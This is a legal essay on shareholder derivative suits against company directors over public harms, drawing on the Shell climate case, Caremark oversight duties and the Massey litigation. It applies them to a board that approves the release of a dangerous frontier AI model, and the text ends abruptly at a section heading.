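# Climate, opioid and disaster suits against company directors as precedent for catastrophic AI risk

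## How shareholders can sue directors over harm to the public

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on a company's behalf, usually against the company's own directors. The claim belongs to the company, so any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders have long used such suits against directors who enriched themselves or ran the business badly. Some have also used them over decisions that endangered the public, in cases about Shell's climate strategy, opioid sales by the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the safety of Boeing's aircraft, and the safety of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

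Shareholders could bring the same kind of suit against the directors of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) if the board approved a model that then did enormous damage. Predicting how a court would respond requires reasoning from older cases in England, Japan and Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate. The laws of the three places differ enough that it matters which law the judge applied in each case.

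### Whose claim it is

Directors owe their duties to the company, a rule that section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006* sets for all general duties in England. They do not owe those duties to people the company injures or to individual shareholders. So if a board harms the company through negligence or dishonesty, the company has the claim and ordinarily decides whether to sue.

A company decides whether to sue through its board. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business and affairs or directs those who do, and those affairs include going to court. English law takes the same position, based on *Foss v Harbottle* (1843). In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), the climate suit against Shell's directors, Mr Justice Trower called this one of the "most basic principles of company law".

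A board that has done wrong is unlikely to vote to sue itself. English judges therefore came to allow an exception that lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf when the alleged wrongdoers control the company and block any independent decision to sue, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *Derivative Claims Demystified*. Delaware has its own version. In both places, judges treat the derivative suit as an intrusion that the shareholder has to justify, partly because litigation costs the company money and an honest board may decide that a good claim is not worth pursuing.

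If the suit succeeds, the directors or their insurers pay the company, not the shareholder who sued. The shareholder gains only to the extent that the payment makes the shares worth more. People whom the company injured get nothing from the suit and have to bring their own claims.

### How harm to the public becomes a loss to the company

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants damages has to identify a loss that the company suffered. Harm to people can quickly lead to such a loss. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners who worked for Massey Energy. Vice Chancellor Strine (2011) described the consequences in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, a decision of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court. Massey faced fines from regulators and claims from the miners'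 families, and it lost the income from the destroyed mine. Its share price fell steeply, and its reputation for safety was by then so poor that the board apparently doubted whether the company could prosper alone. The board agreed to sell it to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. The consequences would have been much the same if the explosion had killed outsiders instead of employees.

For a company that depends on one licensed product, the worst harm may be losing the licence. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay by Jeffrey Saviano and colleagues, counts legal breaches that could stop a company from doing business among the risks that Delaware courts have called "mission-critical". Boards must monitor these risks more rigorously than others. Lawyers use the term "corporate trauma" for the event that damages the company, whether a crash, a fine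 or a mass settlement.

Every step depends on someone outside the boardroom, such as a legislature that set the fine, a jury that awarded damages, or customers who left. If nobody makes the company pay for the harm, the cost falls on others and adds nothing to the damages in a derivative suit. A company could in principle hurt many people lawfully and at a profit, and its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

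A suit against directors may recover little even when the company's loss is large. Strine thought the claims against Massey's directors and officers were probably worth little compared with the whole company, because plaintiffs would struggle to prove the necessary state of mind. If they did, insurers might not pay, and even wealthy directors could hardly cover a sum that mattered to a company of that size. He refused to stop the merger. After a five-year pause, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the derivative claim (*In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*) because the plaintiffs had given up their Massey shares in the merger, and with them the right to sue on Massey's behalf. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the directors had broken their duties.

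### The English rules

Two statutory duties matter most when directors of an English company endanger the public. One is section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which requires directors to act in the way they honestly think most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must have regard to a list of matters that includes long-term consequences, employees' interests, the company's reputation for high standards, and the effect of its operations on the community and the environment. Directors must therefore weigh the public's interests while pursuing the company's success. The official notes on the section, *Commentary on Individual Duties*, use the phrase "enlightened shareholder value" for this approach. Under the notes, lip service to the list is not enough, but directors rather than judges decide strategy, provided the directors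 act in good faith.

Whether a director has breached section 172 depends on what the director actually believed. Trower explained that a director who honestly believes a course of action serves the company does not breach the duty, even if the belief is unreasonable and mistaken. A judge may treat an irrational decision as evidence that the director was not honest, but irrationality alone does not prove a breach.

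Section 174 of the Act is stricter. It holds directors to the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and skill expected of someone in their job, plus any further knowledge they actually have. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, judges once asked only what they could expect of someone with the director's own knowledge and experience. Ignorance no longer lowers the standard, and directors with special expertise must use it, so an engineer on the board has to apply what engineers know. Even so, directors are in breach only if their decision fell outside the range reasonably open to them at the time, not merely because a better one was available.

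A shareholder who wants to enforce either duty needs the court's permission under sections 260 to 264 of the Act, *Derivative claims and proceedings by members*. The claim may concern something the directors have only proposed to do, and the shareholder may have bought the shares before or after the alleged wrong. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* make clear that negligence is enough, even if the director gained nothing from it.

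The court decides whether to give permission in two stages. In the first, under section 261, the judge considers only the shareholder's evidence and must dismiss the application unless it shows a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to justify permission if the other side gave no answer. This requires more than an arguable case, and the judge need not believe everything the shareholder alleges. If the application passes the first stage, the company can submit its own evidence, and the judge applies the criteria in section 263.

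Some answers under that section end the matter. The judge must refuse permission if a director who was trying to promote the company's success would not continue the claim, or if the company authorised the conduct beforehand or ratified it afterwards. (Ratification takes a vote of the shareholders that succeeds without the votes of the director in question.) If neither bar applies, the judge weighs several things together:

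- whether the shareholder is acting in good faith;
- how much importance that same imaginary director would attach to the claim;
- whether the company would be likely to ratify the conduct;
- whether the company has decided not to sue;
- whether the shareholder could sue in their own right instead.

The judge must also pay particular regard to the views of shareholders who have no personal interest in the matter. Danger to the public is not a separate criterion. The judge can consider it, if at all, through section 172, as one of the factors the hypothetical director would consider when deciding whether a lawsuit was good for the company.

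### The Delaware rules

Delaware judges start from the business judgement rule, under which they "won't second-guess board decisions", as the law firm Skadden puts it, if the directors acted honestly, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. To get past the rule, a shareholder has to show that the directors breached their duty of loyalty or their duty of care. Only gross negligence breaches the duty of care. Directors also have a statutory defence if they relied in good faith on the company's officers, or on experts chosen with reasonable care.

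Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most Delaware companies' charters do. The exemption cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law, so plaintiffs who want damages from directors with no conflict of interest must show bad faith.

#### The oversight duty

Often the directors neither ordered the harmful conduct nor knew about it. The Delaware courts took more than forty years to settle what bad faith means in that situation. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about illegal price fixing by a manufacturer's employees, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery reviewed a proposed settlement of a suit against the directors of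 Caremark, a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid for patient referrals in violation of federal law. Allen thought it would be a mistake to read *Graham* as excusing boards from having any reporting system.

Ten years later the Supreme Court adopted his standard. Two swindlers had run a fraudulent investment scheme through accounts at one of AmSouth bank's roughly 600 branches. Bank staff failed to file the suspicious-activity reports required by federal law, and AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Shareholders sued the directors. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) held for the court that directors can breach the oversight duty, or Caremark duty, in two ways. Either they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of risks and problems. In both cases the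 plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Plaintiffs who allege the second kind of breach usually try to prove that the board ignored a red flag, a warning that reached the directors and signalled law-breaking or coming harm to the company clearly enough to require a response.

The AmSouth shareholders conceded that there had been no red flags and relied on the first branch. They lost, even though federal regulators had concluded that the bank's compliance programme lacked adequate board oversight. The bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, a compliance officer who presented to the board every year, and a board committee that looked at the programme each quarter. Holland thought the plaintiffs were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

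Holland also explained why the charter exemption does not protect directors who act in bad faith. The exemption never covers breaches of the duty of loyalty, and he reasoned that this duty includes good faith because a director cannot be loyal to a company without honestly believing that their actions serve it. Courts still decide cases on the distinction between bad faith and carelessness. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a new suit against Boeing's directors, and *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) identifies the same distinction between knowing neglect and gross negligence in the ruling.

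#### The Massey claim

A fully informed board can also act in bad faith. Holland repeated a list of examples from an earlier case about Disney, including a director who acts with intent to violate positive law, meaning binding rules such as statutes, regulations and licence conditions. In a Massey claim, shareholders allege that directors knowingly had the company break the law for profit. Shareholders brought one over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales.

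The name comes from the coal-mine case. By Strine's account, Massey's managers were convinced they knew better than the safety regulators and, with the board's knowledge, accepted regular accusations of safety violations as ordinary. In 2005 the chief executive, Don Blankenship, wrote to mine superintendents telling them to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal". In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to wilful safety violations over a fire that had killed two miners, and the Upper Big Branch disaster followed two years later.

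Delaware's corporate statute supports a Massey claim because it allows people to form companies only for lawful business or purposes. Directors therefore cannot defend a deliberate violation of the law by showing that it would have been profitable. The plaintiff has to prove that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, whereas an oversight claim requires proof that they knew they were neglecting their own duties.

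#### Demand futility

Courts usually face these questions before anyone has proved anything, because the board ordinarily controls the company's claims. A Delaware shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show demand futility, meaning that the board could not decide impartially. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The shareholder may sue without asking if at least half the directors each meet at least one of three conditions: the director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

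The facts show how hard this can be in a company with a dominant founder. Facebook's board had approved a plan that would let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook spent more than $20 million on its defence before dropping the plan. It then paid over $68 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover the money. The fund had to disqualify five of the nine directors, and Facebook did not dispute three, so it needed two of the four still in dispute. None of the four had gained personally. None faced liability either, because Facebook's charter exempted them from damages for carelessness and the fund alleged nothing worse. To challenge their independence, the fund pointed to one director's friendship with Zuckerberg, another's advertising business with Facebook, and a shared belief that founders should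 keep control of their companies. The court found that this was not enough, and the fund lost.

Because the exemption clause protects directors from damages for carelessness, courts consider them able to decide impartially whether the company should sue, so the board keeps control of the claim. The clause does not protect officers, such as the chief executive, in a derivative suit, but a careless officer may still escape liability if an impartial board prefers not to sue.

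### What a precedent is worth

On Delaware law, a Court of Chancery judge must follow what the Delaware Supreme Court has decided. Most other authority is only persuasive, including rulings by fellow Chancery judges, remarks that a decision did not depend on, and judgments from other states and countries. Allen had no power to overrule *Graham* in 1996, so he read it narrowly. His own standard did not bind the Supreme Court, which later chose to adopt it in *Stone*. In the Facebook case, the Supreme Court adopted its three questions from the Chancery judge below and, in the same opinion, declined to follow a different Chancery ruling. A ruling's weight depends on the court in which the judge was sitting, so the 2026 Boeing ruling counts as a Chancery decision. Morgan Zurn, who made it, is a Supreme Court justice, but as Skadden notes, she was sitting as a Vice Chancellor.

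A Delaware judge can treat English and Japanese judgments only as persuasive authority, because they interpret different statutes and the law of the place where a company incorporates governs the duties its directors owe it. Trower applied that principle when he held that Dutch law could not add to the duties that Shell's directors owed to Shell. In England, his High Court ruling carries weight with other High Court judges but does not strictly bind them.

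A second reason for caution is that many of these rulings come at the start of a case. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. If the suit survives, the judge has decided only that those facts would amount to a breach if true. Often the parties then settle, and no court decides whether they are true. An earlier Boeing suit got past this stage and ended in 2021 in what Ervine describes as one of the largest derivative settlements ever, with no trial of the directors' conduct. In *Massey*, Strine thought the oversight claims were well pleaded and likely to survive a motion to dismiss, according to *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, a summary by Potter Anderson, a law firm that acted for Alpha. But he was deciding whether to block a merger,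 and he held nobody liable.

A dismissal doesn't show that the directors acted properly. It may mean only that the complaint gave too little reason to take the claim away from the board, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that an impartial board might decline to pursue a claim that would probably succeed. In England, a judge who finds a prima facie case may still refuse permission to continue the claim at the second stage, after hearing from the company.

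In the hard case for a frontier AI developer, the board has a safety committee and reads its reports. The committee warns that a new model might cause a catastrophe outside the company, but nobody can state the probability with confidence. The release would break no statute or licence condition, competitors are close behind, and the directors honestly believe that going ahead is best for the company. Would a court treat their approval as an ordinary business decision, or are some dangers to other people so great that directors may not accept them on the company's behalf?

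## Deference to directors who have weighed a risk: the Shell climate case

The English High Court answered a closely related question in 2023, in a case about climate change. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, wanted to sue Shell's eleven directors on the company's behalf for mismanaging the risk that climate change posed to the business. The directors had described the risk in Shell's annual reports and published a strategy for dealing with it. ClientEarth argued that the strategy could not work, so the court had to decide how far a judge may examine a plan that a board has considered and adopted in good faith.

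ClientEarth's claim against Shell's directors never got beyond the first stage of the permission procedure. ClientEarth wrote to the board in March 2022 and filed the claim on 8 February 2023. ClientEarth (2024) describes it as the first attempt anywhere to hold directors liable for mismanaging climate risk. Mr Justice Trower dismissed the application on 12 May after reading the papers. ClientEarth used its right to an oral hearing, which took place on 12 July, and he dismissed the claim again on 24 July. On 14 November, in *ClientEarth –v– Shell Plc & Ors*, Lord Justice Newey refused permission to appeal, which ended the case.

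### What ClientEarth said the directors had done wrong

Shell's directors owe their duties to Shell, so ClientEarth had to show that they were harming the company, not just that Shell was warming the planet. According to its evidence, the main danger was that customers would buy less oil and gas and pay less for it, leaving Shell with fields and plants that were no longer profitable. The directors had themselves named lower demand and lower margins as Shell's principal climate-related financial risk.

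In April 2021 Shell's board adopted an energy transition strategy that set a target of becoming a net-zero business by 2050. The strategy also committed the company to the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which is to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what Shell emits directly, for example in producing oil and gas, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it uses. Scope 3 covers what customers emit when they use Shell's products, and it made up more than 90% of the total. The board planned to halve Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030. For Scope 3, it had no target for the absolute amount before 2050, but it planned to cut the carbon intensity of the products it sold (emissions per unit of energy) by 20% by 2030. Lower intensity does not guarantee lower emissions. If Shell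 cut intensity by 20% but sold 25% more energy, total emissions would stay the same.

ClientEarth alleged three breaches of duty. One was that the board had promised net zero by 2050 but had set no adequate interim target for the vast majority of Shell's emissions.

ClientEarth also criticised how Shell planned to cut emissions. It listed 27 large oil and gas projects under construction, holding 2.48 billion barrels of oil, and discovered fields that Shell might develop, holding almost 6.1 billion more. It criticised the board for relying on carbon capture, which it called expensive, underdeveloped and useful only for Scope 1 emissions. It also objected to the board's reliance on carbon credits from nature-based projects, whose benefits it thought were overstated. Shell's renewables business accounted for only 12% to 14% of its capital spending in 2021 and 2022, and of its projected capital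 spending for 2023.

The remaining allegation was that the directors had no plan to obey a Dutch court order. In May 2021 the court had ordered Shell to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030.

### Six duties the judge would not add

ClientEarth relied on sections 172 and 174 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the duties to promote the company's success and to take reasonable care. It also argued that for a company such as Shell these general duties had six "necessary incidents". The directors had to:

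- base their judgements about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
- give climate risk appropriate weight;
- take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profitability and resilience in a shift to an economy consistent with 1.5°C;
- adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets;
- keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors;
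- take reasonable steps to make sure that Shell met its legal obligations.

Shell objected that these duties were too vague to enforce against individuals. It also argued that they took away the directors' freedom to decide how much weight to give each factor in section 172, conflicted with the subjective test in that section, and needlessly elaborated the duty of care. Trower agreed. By the July hearing, ClientEarth was arguing instead that the six duties followed logically from the strategy Shell's board had adopted, rather than applying automatically to any company like Shell. Trower thought they still amounted to instructions on how to run the business and gave climate risk an "overriding status" among the board's concerns.

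Newey also held that the six duties did not exist as such, but that the matters they described could still be things directors had unreasonably ignored, in breach of the ordinary duty of care. On his approach, a judge should ask whether the directors unreasonably failed to give climate risk appropriate weight, not just whether they gave it appropriate weight. The claimant therefore has to prove more. A judge who would have given the risk more weight might find a breach under ClientEarth's version, but under Newey's the judge must also be satisfied that no reasonable director could have weighed it as Shell's did.

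### Honest belief and reasonable decisions

ClientEarth explicitly framed its case for the July hearing as an "irrationality challenge", according to a summary by the barristers' chambers Erskine Chambers (2023). It argued that the directors had breached section 172, section 174 or both if their decisions were irrational.

This argument failed under section 172 because irrationality is only evidence of bad faith, not a breach in itself. Trower relied on Lord Wilberforce's statement in a 1974 case that "There is no appeal on merits from management decisions to courts of law".

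ClientEarth disputed this in its application to the Court of Appeal. It cited a 1988 decision, *ex p Glossop*. The judge in that case said that directors could not justify whatever they did by saying they had acted honestly in the company's interests, and compared courts' review of boards with their review of local authorities. ClientEarth's *Claimant's Skeleton Argument for Permission to Appeal*, the written outline of its case, warned that on Trower's reading shareholders would have no remedy even if an entire board acted irrationally.

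That warning looks overstated, because a decision outside the reasonable range breaches section 174 even if the directors made it honestly. Trower stated a strict test, under which ClientEarth had to show a prima facie case that there was "no basis on which the Directors could reasonably have come to the conclusion" that their actions were in Shell's interests. An irrational board would fail that test too, so losing the argument about section 172 hurt ClientEarth less than it supposed. In any case, Newey concluded that ClientEarth had no viable case under section 172, observing that its claim did not appear to allege that the directors had acted against what they themselves thought was good for Shell.

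The case therefore depended on section 174, and its test leaves directors a lot of room. Directors who adopt a plan that most competent boards would have rejected are not in breach if a few such boards could have defended it on reasonable grounds. The size of the danger to outsiders is not part of the test. A greater danger may narrow the range of decisions a reasonable director could defend, but the claimant has to prove that it does.

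### A real risk, and too little proof of a bad response

Trower accepted that ClientEarth had a prima facie case that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change, and Shell broadly agreed. This did not change the result, because he thought the "more important question" was how the directors had responded to those risks and whether their response was a breach of duty. He found ClientEarth's evidence on that question inadequate in several ways.

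#### No expert witness

Paul Benson, a senior lawyer at ClientEarth, had assembled the research in a very long witness statement. He said he had no expertise in climate science, macroeconomics, price forecasting or carbon markets and was not offering an expert opinion. Trower treated much of the statement as other people's opinions presented as fact, and gave it very little weight. ClientEarth was accusing eleven people of decisions that no reasonable director could have made. Trower thought that such a serious allegation needed expert analysis, even at this early stage, of why all of them had got it so wrong. He compared directors with professionals, against whom a negligence claim may sometimes fail at the outset if it lacks expert support.

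ClientEarth answered that it had always intended to file expert evidence later, since it did not yet have the court's permission and could not know which facts Shell would dispute. Shell had not challenged Benson's account of the research. ClientEarth also objected to the comparison with professionals, because directors have no common professional standard about which an expert could testify. Newey replied that Trower had not demanded expert evidence in every case, but had justifiably demanded it here because the allegations were so serious.

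Lord Carnwath, a retired Supreme Court judge, made the strongest criticism of this part of the ruling. He pointed out in his paper *ClientEarth v Shell* (Carnwath, 2024) that when someone challenges a local authority's decision, a lawyer's witness statement commonly sets out the facts and nobody asks for an expert. He thought the dispute was about the directors' decision-making and did not depend on technical questions, and that the court could deal with any such question if it came up later.

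The judge's objection to the lack of expert evidence is stronger for some parts of the claim than for others. Shell's own documents show, without an expert's help, that it had no absolute Scope 3 target before 2050. But whether an oil company can sensibly open new gas fields and still reach net zero depends on forecasts of demand, prices and technology, and Benson had disclaimed expertise in most of those subjects.

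#### No agreed method

Trower also found no prima facie case that there was a "universally accepted methodology" by which Shell could achieve its planned reductions. Without such a methodology or an expert, he found it very hard to say that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's route. Benson had conceded a slightly different point, that there was no single accepted method for assessing whether a company's plan is consistent with the Paris Agreement.

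ClientEarth argued in its *Claimant's Skeleton Argument for Oral Hearing on 12.07.2023* (2023) that there might be many reasonable ways to reach net zero, but a court could still see that Shell's was not one of them. Carnwath agreed that the lack of a universally accepted method did not answer the complaint that the directors had failed to adopt any credible one.

That seems logically right, but in practice the lack of an agreed yardstick makes a breach much harder to prove. Each side can find experts who use the yardstick that suits it, and directors who follow a respectable minority view are probably still within the reasonable range. Anyone trying to prove that a board had misjudged the probability of an AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form, because AI risk lacks the well-developed models that climate science has.

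#### No account of the overall balance

Trower called it a fundamental defect that ClientEarth discussed only climate risk. The directors of a company as large as Shell have to weigh that risk against many other commercial concerns, and he regarded this as a "classic management decision" that courts are ill-equipped to interfere with. ClientEarth had not explained how the directors had weighed all these concerns together so badly that no reasonable director could have agreed with them.

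ClientEarth protested that only the directors knew how they had reached their decisions. A shareholder cannot be expected to analyse a board's private deliberations before disclosure, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. Disclosure comes only after the court has given permission for the claim to proceed, and the shareholder may need the documents to get that permission. This is a real difficulty for any outsider, and the ruling does little to solve it.

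### Holding the board to its own strategy

ClientEarth's best argument was designed to avoid the problem of balance altogether. If the board had already decided what Shell needed, the judge would not have to. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Climate change poses a material risk to Shell, and the directors must manage it.
2. The directors have decided that reaching net zero by 2050, in line with the 1.5°C goal, is necessary to protect shareholders' long-term interests. ClientEarth agrees, and nobody is asking the court to review that decision.
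3. It is possible to measure objectively whether Shell's plans are consistent with that goal.
4. Measured in this way, the plans fall far short.
5. Directors who consider an outcome necessary cannot reasonably adopt plans that are unlikely to produce it.
6. The plans are therefore outside the range of reasonable decisions, and the directors are in breach of section 174.

For the fourth step, ClientEarth cited four research organisations that had independently concluded that Shell's plans would miss the net-zero target. One had calculated that Shell's absolute emissions would need to fall by 36% between 2019 and 2030 under the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, and forecast that they would rise by 3% on Shell's current course. That scenario also required no new oil and gas supply beyond what was already in development. At the 2021 annual meeting, Shell's former chief executive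 had been unable to say how much the company would emit in total in 2030, even if it hit its intensity targets. Shell publicly disclosed that it expected no change in its absolute Scope 3 emissions for 2022, 2023, 2030 and 2035.

The argument is attractive because the board has already said how much weight Shell should give the climate, so the judge needs only to ask whether the means the board chose can achieve its aim.

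Trower agreed with Shell that if a court should not interfere with the choice of a strategy, it should show the same restraint about how the board carries it out. Adopting a climate strategy did not change the directors' underlying duties. While in office, they have to keep an open mind and keep weighing climate against everything else that affects the company.

This reply casts doubt on the second premise. ClientEarth read the directors' strategy as showing that they thought net zero "necessary". But a board can sincerely aim for net zero by 2050 without being willing to accept every sacrifice to get there. Shell's 2022 progress report suggests that this was the board's position. *ClientEarth v Shell plc and the (Un)Suitability of UK Company Law* (Iglesias-Rodríguez, 2023) quotes a passage in which Shell reported that the board had considered an absolute Scope 3 target and found it contrary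 to shareholders' financial interests. If so, the directors had weighed and rejected the measure that ClientEarth said no reasonable director could do without.

Carnwath thought Trower had missed the point by answering that the directors had other things to balance, because they had already done that balancing when they adopted the strategy. He thought the remaining question was whether they had any credible policies for carrying it out, and he could not tell from the judgment which policies, if any, Shell relied on. ClientEarth added on appeal that Shell had never suggested it had abandoned the strategy or ranked it below other aims. Newey did not address this argument separately. He quoted Trower's passage about competing considerations with approval and went on to the evidence.

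Carnwath has a point, because saying that directors have many things to consider does not fully answer someone who says that a plan cannot achieve its declared purpose. But ClientEarth's evidence mostly showed that in 2023 Shell was off course for its 2050 target, which is weaker than showing that the target was out of reach. The board had 27 years left in which it could change course or change the target.

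The argument should be stronger where the commitment is specific and the deadline is close. Suppose an AI developer's board adopts a policy of not releasing any model that hasn't passed a particular safety test, because it believes the company could not survive the alternative, and then approves a release without the test. A judge could see the mismatch without an expert or a forecast. The directors could still reply that they had reconsidered the policy, and Trower's insistence on an open mind would help them. But they would need to have actually reconsidered it, and a board that had simply ignored its own rule would have trouble claiming that it had.

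### An order from a foreign court

The Dutch order looked like a way around the directors' discretion, since a company must obey a court order and can't just weigh it against other considerations. Shell had appealed, but the order applied in the meantime. It required Shell to achieve the cut for Scope 1 emissions and to make its best efforts for Scopes 2 and 3. ClientEarth argued that directors who know of a court order against their company must take reasonable steps to make the company obey it. It relied on a 1990 Court of Appeal decision, *Attorney-General for Tuvalu v Philatelic Distribution Corpn*.

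Trower distinguished that case because it concerned directors' liability for contempt of court. In his May judgment he accepted that a director must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company obeys an English court's order. But he found no authority that directors owe this to the company as a separate duty, and only a duty owed to the company could give Shell a claim against them. He took the same view of foreign orders, and held that Dutch law could not add to the duties the directors owed Shell. The only question was whether their response to the Dutch order breached their ordinary duties of good faith and care.

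ClientEarth could not show that it did. A Dutch law professor, Antonius van Mierlo, had written a letter saying that Shell had to start taking measures at once. Trower read the Dutch judgment himself and found a passage, not mentioned in the letter, that gave Shell "total freedom" to decide how to comply. The Dutch court had also accepted that Shell was not yet acting unlawfully. ClientEarth also cited remarks by Shell's former chief executive, including one that the company had no plans to change its strategy because of the order. Trower thought these fell far short of showing that the directors did not genuinely intend to comply with the best-efforts part of the order.

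ClientEarth argued on appeal that Trower should not have interpreted a Dutch judgment on his own and should have taken the professor's letter at its "reasonable highest", the approach both sides had accepted for evidence at this stage. Newey saw no solid grounds for thinking Trower was mistaken.

The Dutch court had left the method to Shell and set a deadline that was still more than seven years away at the time of the July judgment, so the directors still had a choice of means for a court to respect. Trower did not hold that directors may disregard a foreign court. If the order had forbidden a particular act and the directors had done it anyway, they would have found it much harder to describe their decision as commercial judgement. ClientEarth would still have had to prove a breach of section 172 or 174, but it could have relied on an obvious failure to comply instead of a disputed forecast.

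### How much the ruling settles

Commentators disagree about whether the law or ClientEarth's case was at fault. Varottil (2023) wrote in *ClientEarth-Shell*, after the May ruling, that Trower had adopted the business judgement rule in substance, although no English statute contains it. He expected future suits to be limited to extreme cases, in which a board had taken a position on climate risk that no board would normally take.

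Iglesias-Rodríguez thought the claim had no solid legal basis. In his view, English judges who apply the duty of care look mainly at how directors reached a decision: whether they informed themselves, considered the information and monitored the business. ClientEarth attacked the content of the decision and did not accuse Shell's board of failing to do any of these things. Trower did not go quite as far as Iglesias-Rodríguez, since he left room for a claim against a plan so bad that no reasonable director could have adopted it. But Iglesias-Rodríguez's reading explains why a claimant who objects only to a well-informed board's decision has so little chance.

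Others concluded that the law itself needs attention. Benson told Board Agenda (2024) that the judgment raised the question of whether English courts give directors too much discretion. Gibbs-Kneller (2023) addressed *Corporate strategy on climate risk in the courtroom* to Parliament. Directors' views of what is best for their company can conflict with the aims of environmental law, and Gibbs-Kneller warned that without effective public rules the UK might fail to meet its international climate obligations. Carnwath, by contrast, thought the existing Act could have supported the claim and called the outcome a "missed opportunity".

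A better-prepared claimant might get further under the same law. Much of Trower's reasoning concerned what ClientEarth had failed to prove, and Newey expressly limited the demand for expert evidence to the facts of this case. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), the barristers Richard Honey and Tobin Byers advised future claimants to obtain independent expert evidence that the company's chosen means were unreasonable, and to explain how the directors went wrong in weighing climate against their other concerns. An expert on emissions could help with the evidence but probably not with the explanation, which would need someone who understands how an oil company makes its investment decisions. In *The Pursuit of Corporate Accountability* (2024), Adeyeye thought the cost of such evidence at the first stage was likely to be "astronomical", which is hard to reconcile with Parliament's wish for an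 accessible procedure.

The Court of Appeal has commented on the Shell ruling once, in *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme* (2023). Members of a university pension scheme had sued the directors of the company that runs it, partly because it kept investing in fossil fuels without what they considered a proper plan. The High Court had held that those investments were well within the company's discretion. Adeyeye reports that Lady Justice Asplin found the Shell case of limited help, because Trower had ruled before Shell filed any evidence. The court therefore did not settle how much a shareholder has to prove at the first stage.

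A board that never considered the risk would be in a weaker position than Shell's. In his lecture *Directors' duties and climate change*, Lord Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, said that the test under section 172 becomes objective when a director has not considered whether an action was in the company's interests. A judge then asks whether an intelligent and honest person in the director's position could reasonably have believed that it was. The same test applies to a director who unreasonably overlooks a "very material interest". Sales thought this could catch directors who completely failed to take climate risk into account.

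Shell's directors were well outside that category. Trower noted that ClientEarth itself argued that they had policies and targets, which was inconsistent with any suggestion that they had not considered the matter. Two boards could therefore make the same dangerous decision but face different tests under section 172 if only one had discussed the danger first.

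## Whose interests the suit must serve: the company, its shareholders or the public

In both England and Delaware, harm to the public counts in a derivative suit only to the extent that it causes the company a loss. Fines and damages can make a company pay for most of the harm from an ordinary accident, but not from a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has.

### A worked example

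Suppose that a company worth $100 billion has to decide whether to release an AI model. There is a 99% probability that the release goes well and adds $20 billion to the company's value. There is a 1% probability that the model causes $5 trillion of harm, a figure that includes the destruction of the company itself. The expected result (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability) depends on whose losses the board counts:

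- For the company: (99% × $20 billion) − (1% × $100 billion) = a gain of $18.8 billion.
- For everyone, including the company: (99% × $20 billion) − (1% × $5,000 billion) = a loss of $30.2 billion.

The example assumes that the board knows the probabilities, that deaths and injuries can be valued in dollars, and that the company judges the release only by its average result, so it would not pay extra to avoid ruin. It also leaves out the public's gains from a successful model. If those gains exceeded about $30.5 billion when the release went well, the expected result for everyone combined would be positive too. The release therefore isn't necessarily wrong, but a board could work out the right answer for its shareholders without considering the public's gains or losses.

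The company would expect the same $18.8 billion whether the harm were $200 billion or $50 trillion, because either would destroy it. Stricter liability would not change this, because even if a court ordered the company to pay for all the harm, the victims could collect only what the company owned, plus any insurance.

On these figures, the release is a good bet for the company until the probability of catastrophe reaches one in six. If gains and losses to everyone are counted, it stops being a good bet at about one in 250. A board that cared only about the company's expected value would go ahead with the release at any probability between the two.

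A shareholder who sued over such a decision would struggle. After a disaster the company would have a $100 billion loss to claim for, but the directors could answer that the bet was a good one for the company when they made it. In England, a board that never considered the danger might breach section 172, but the section does not require directors to give the public's losses the same weight as the company's gains.

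### Shareholders who own a piece of everything

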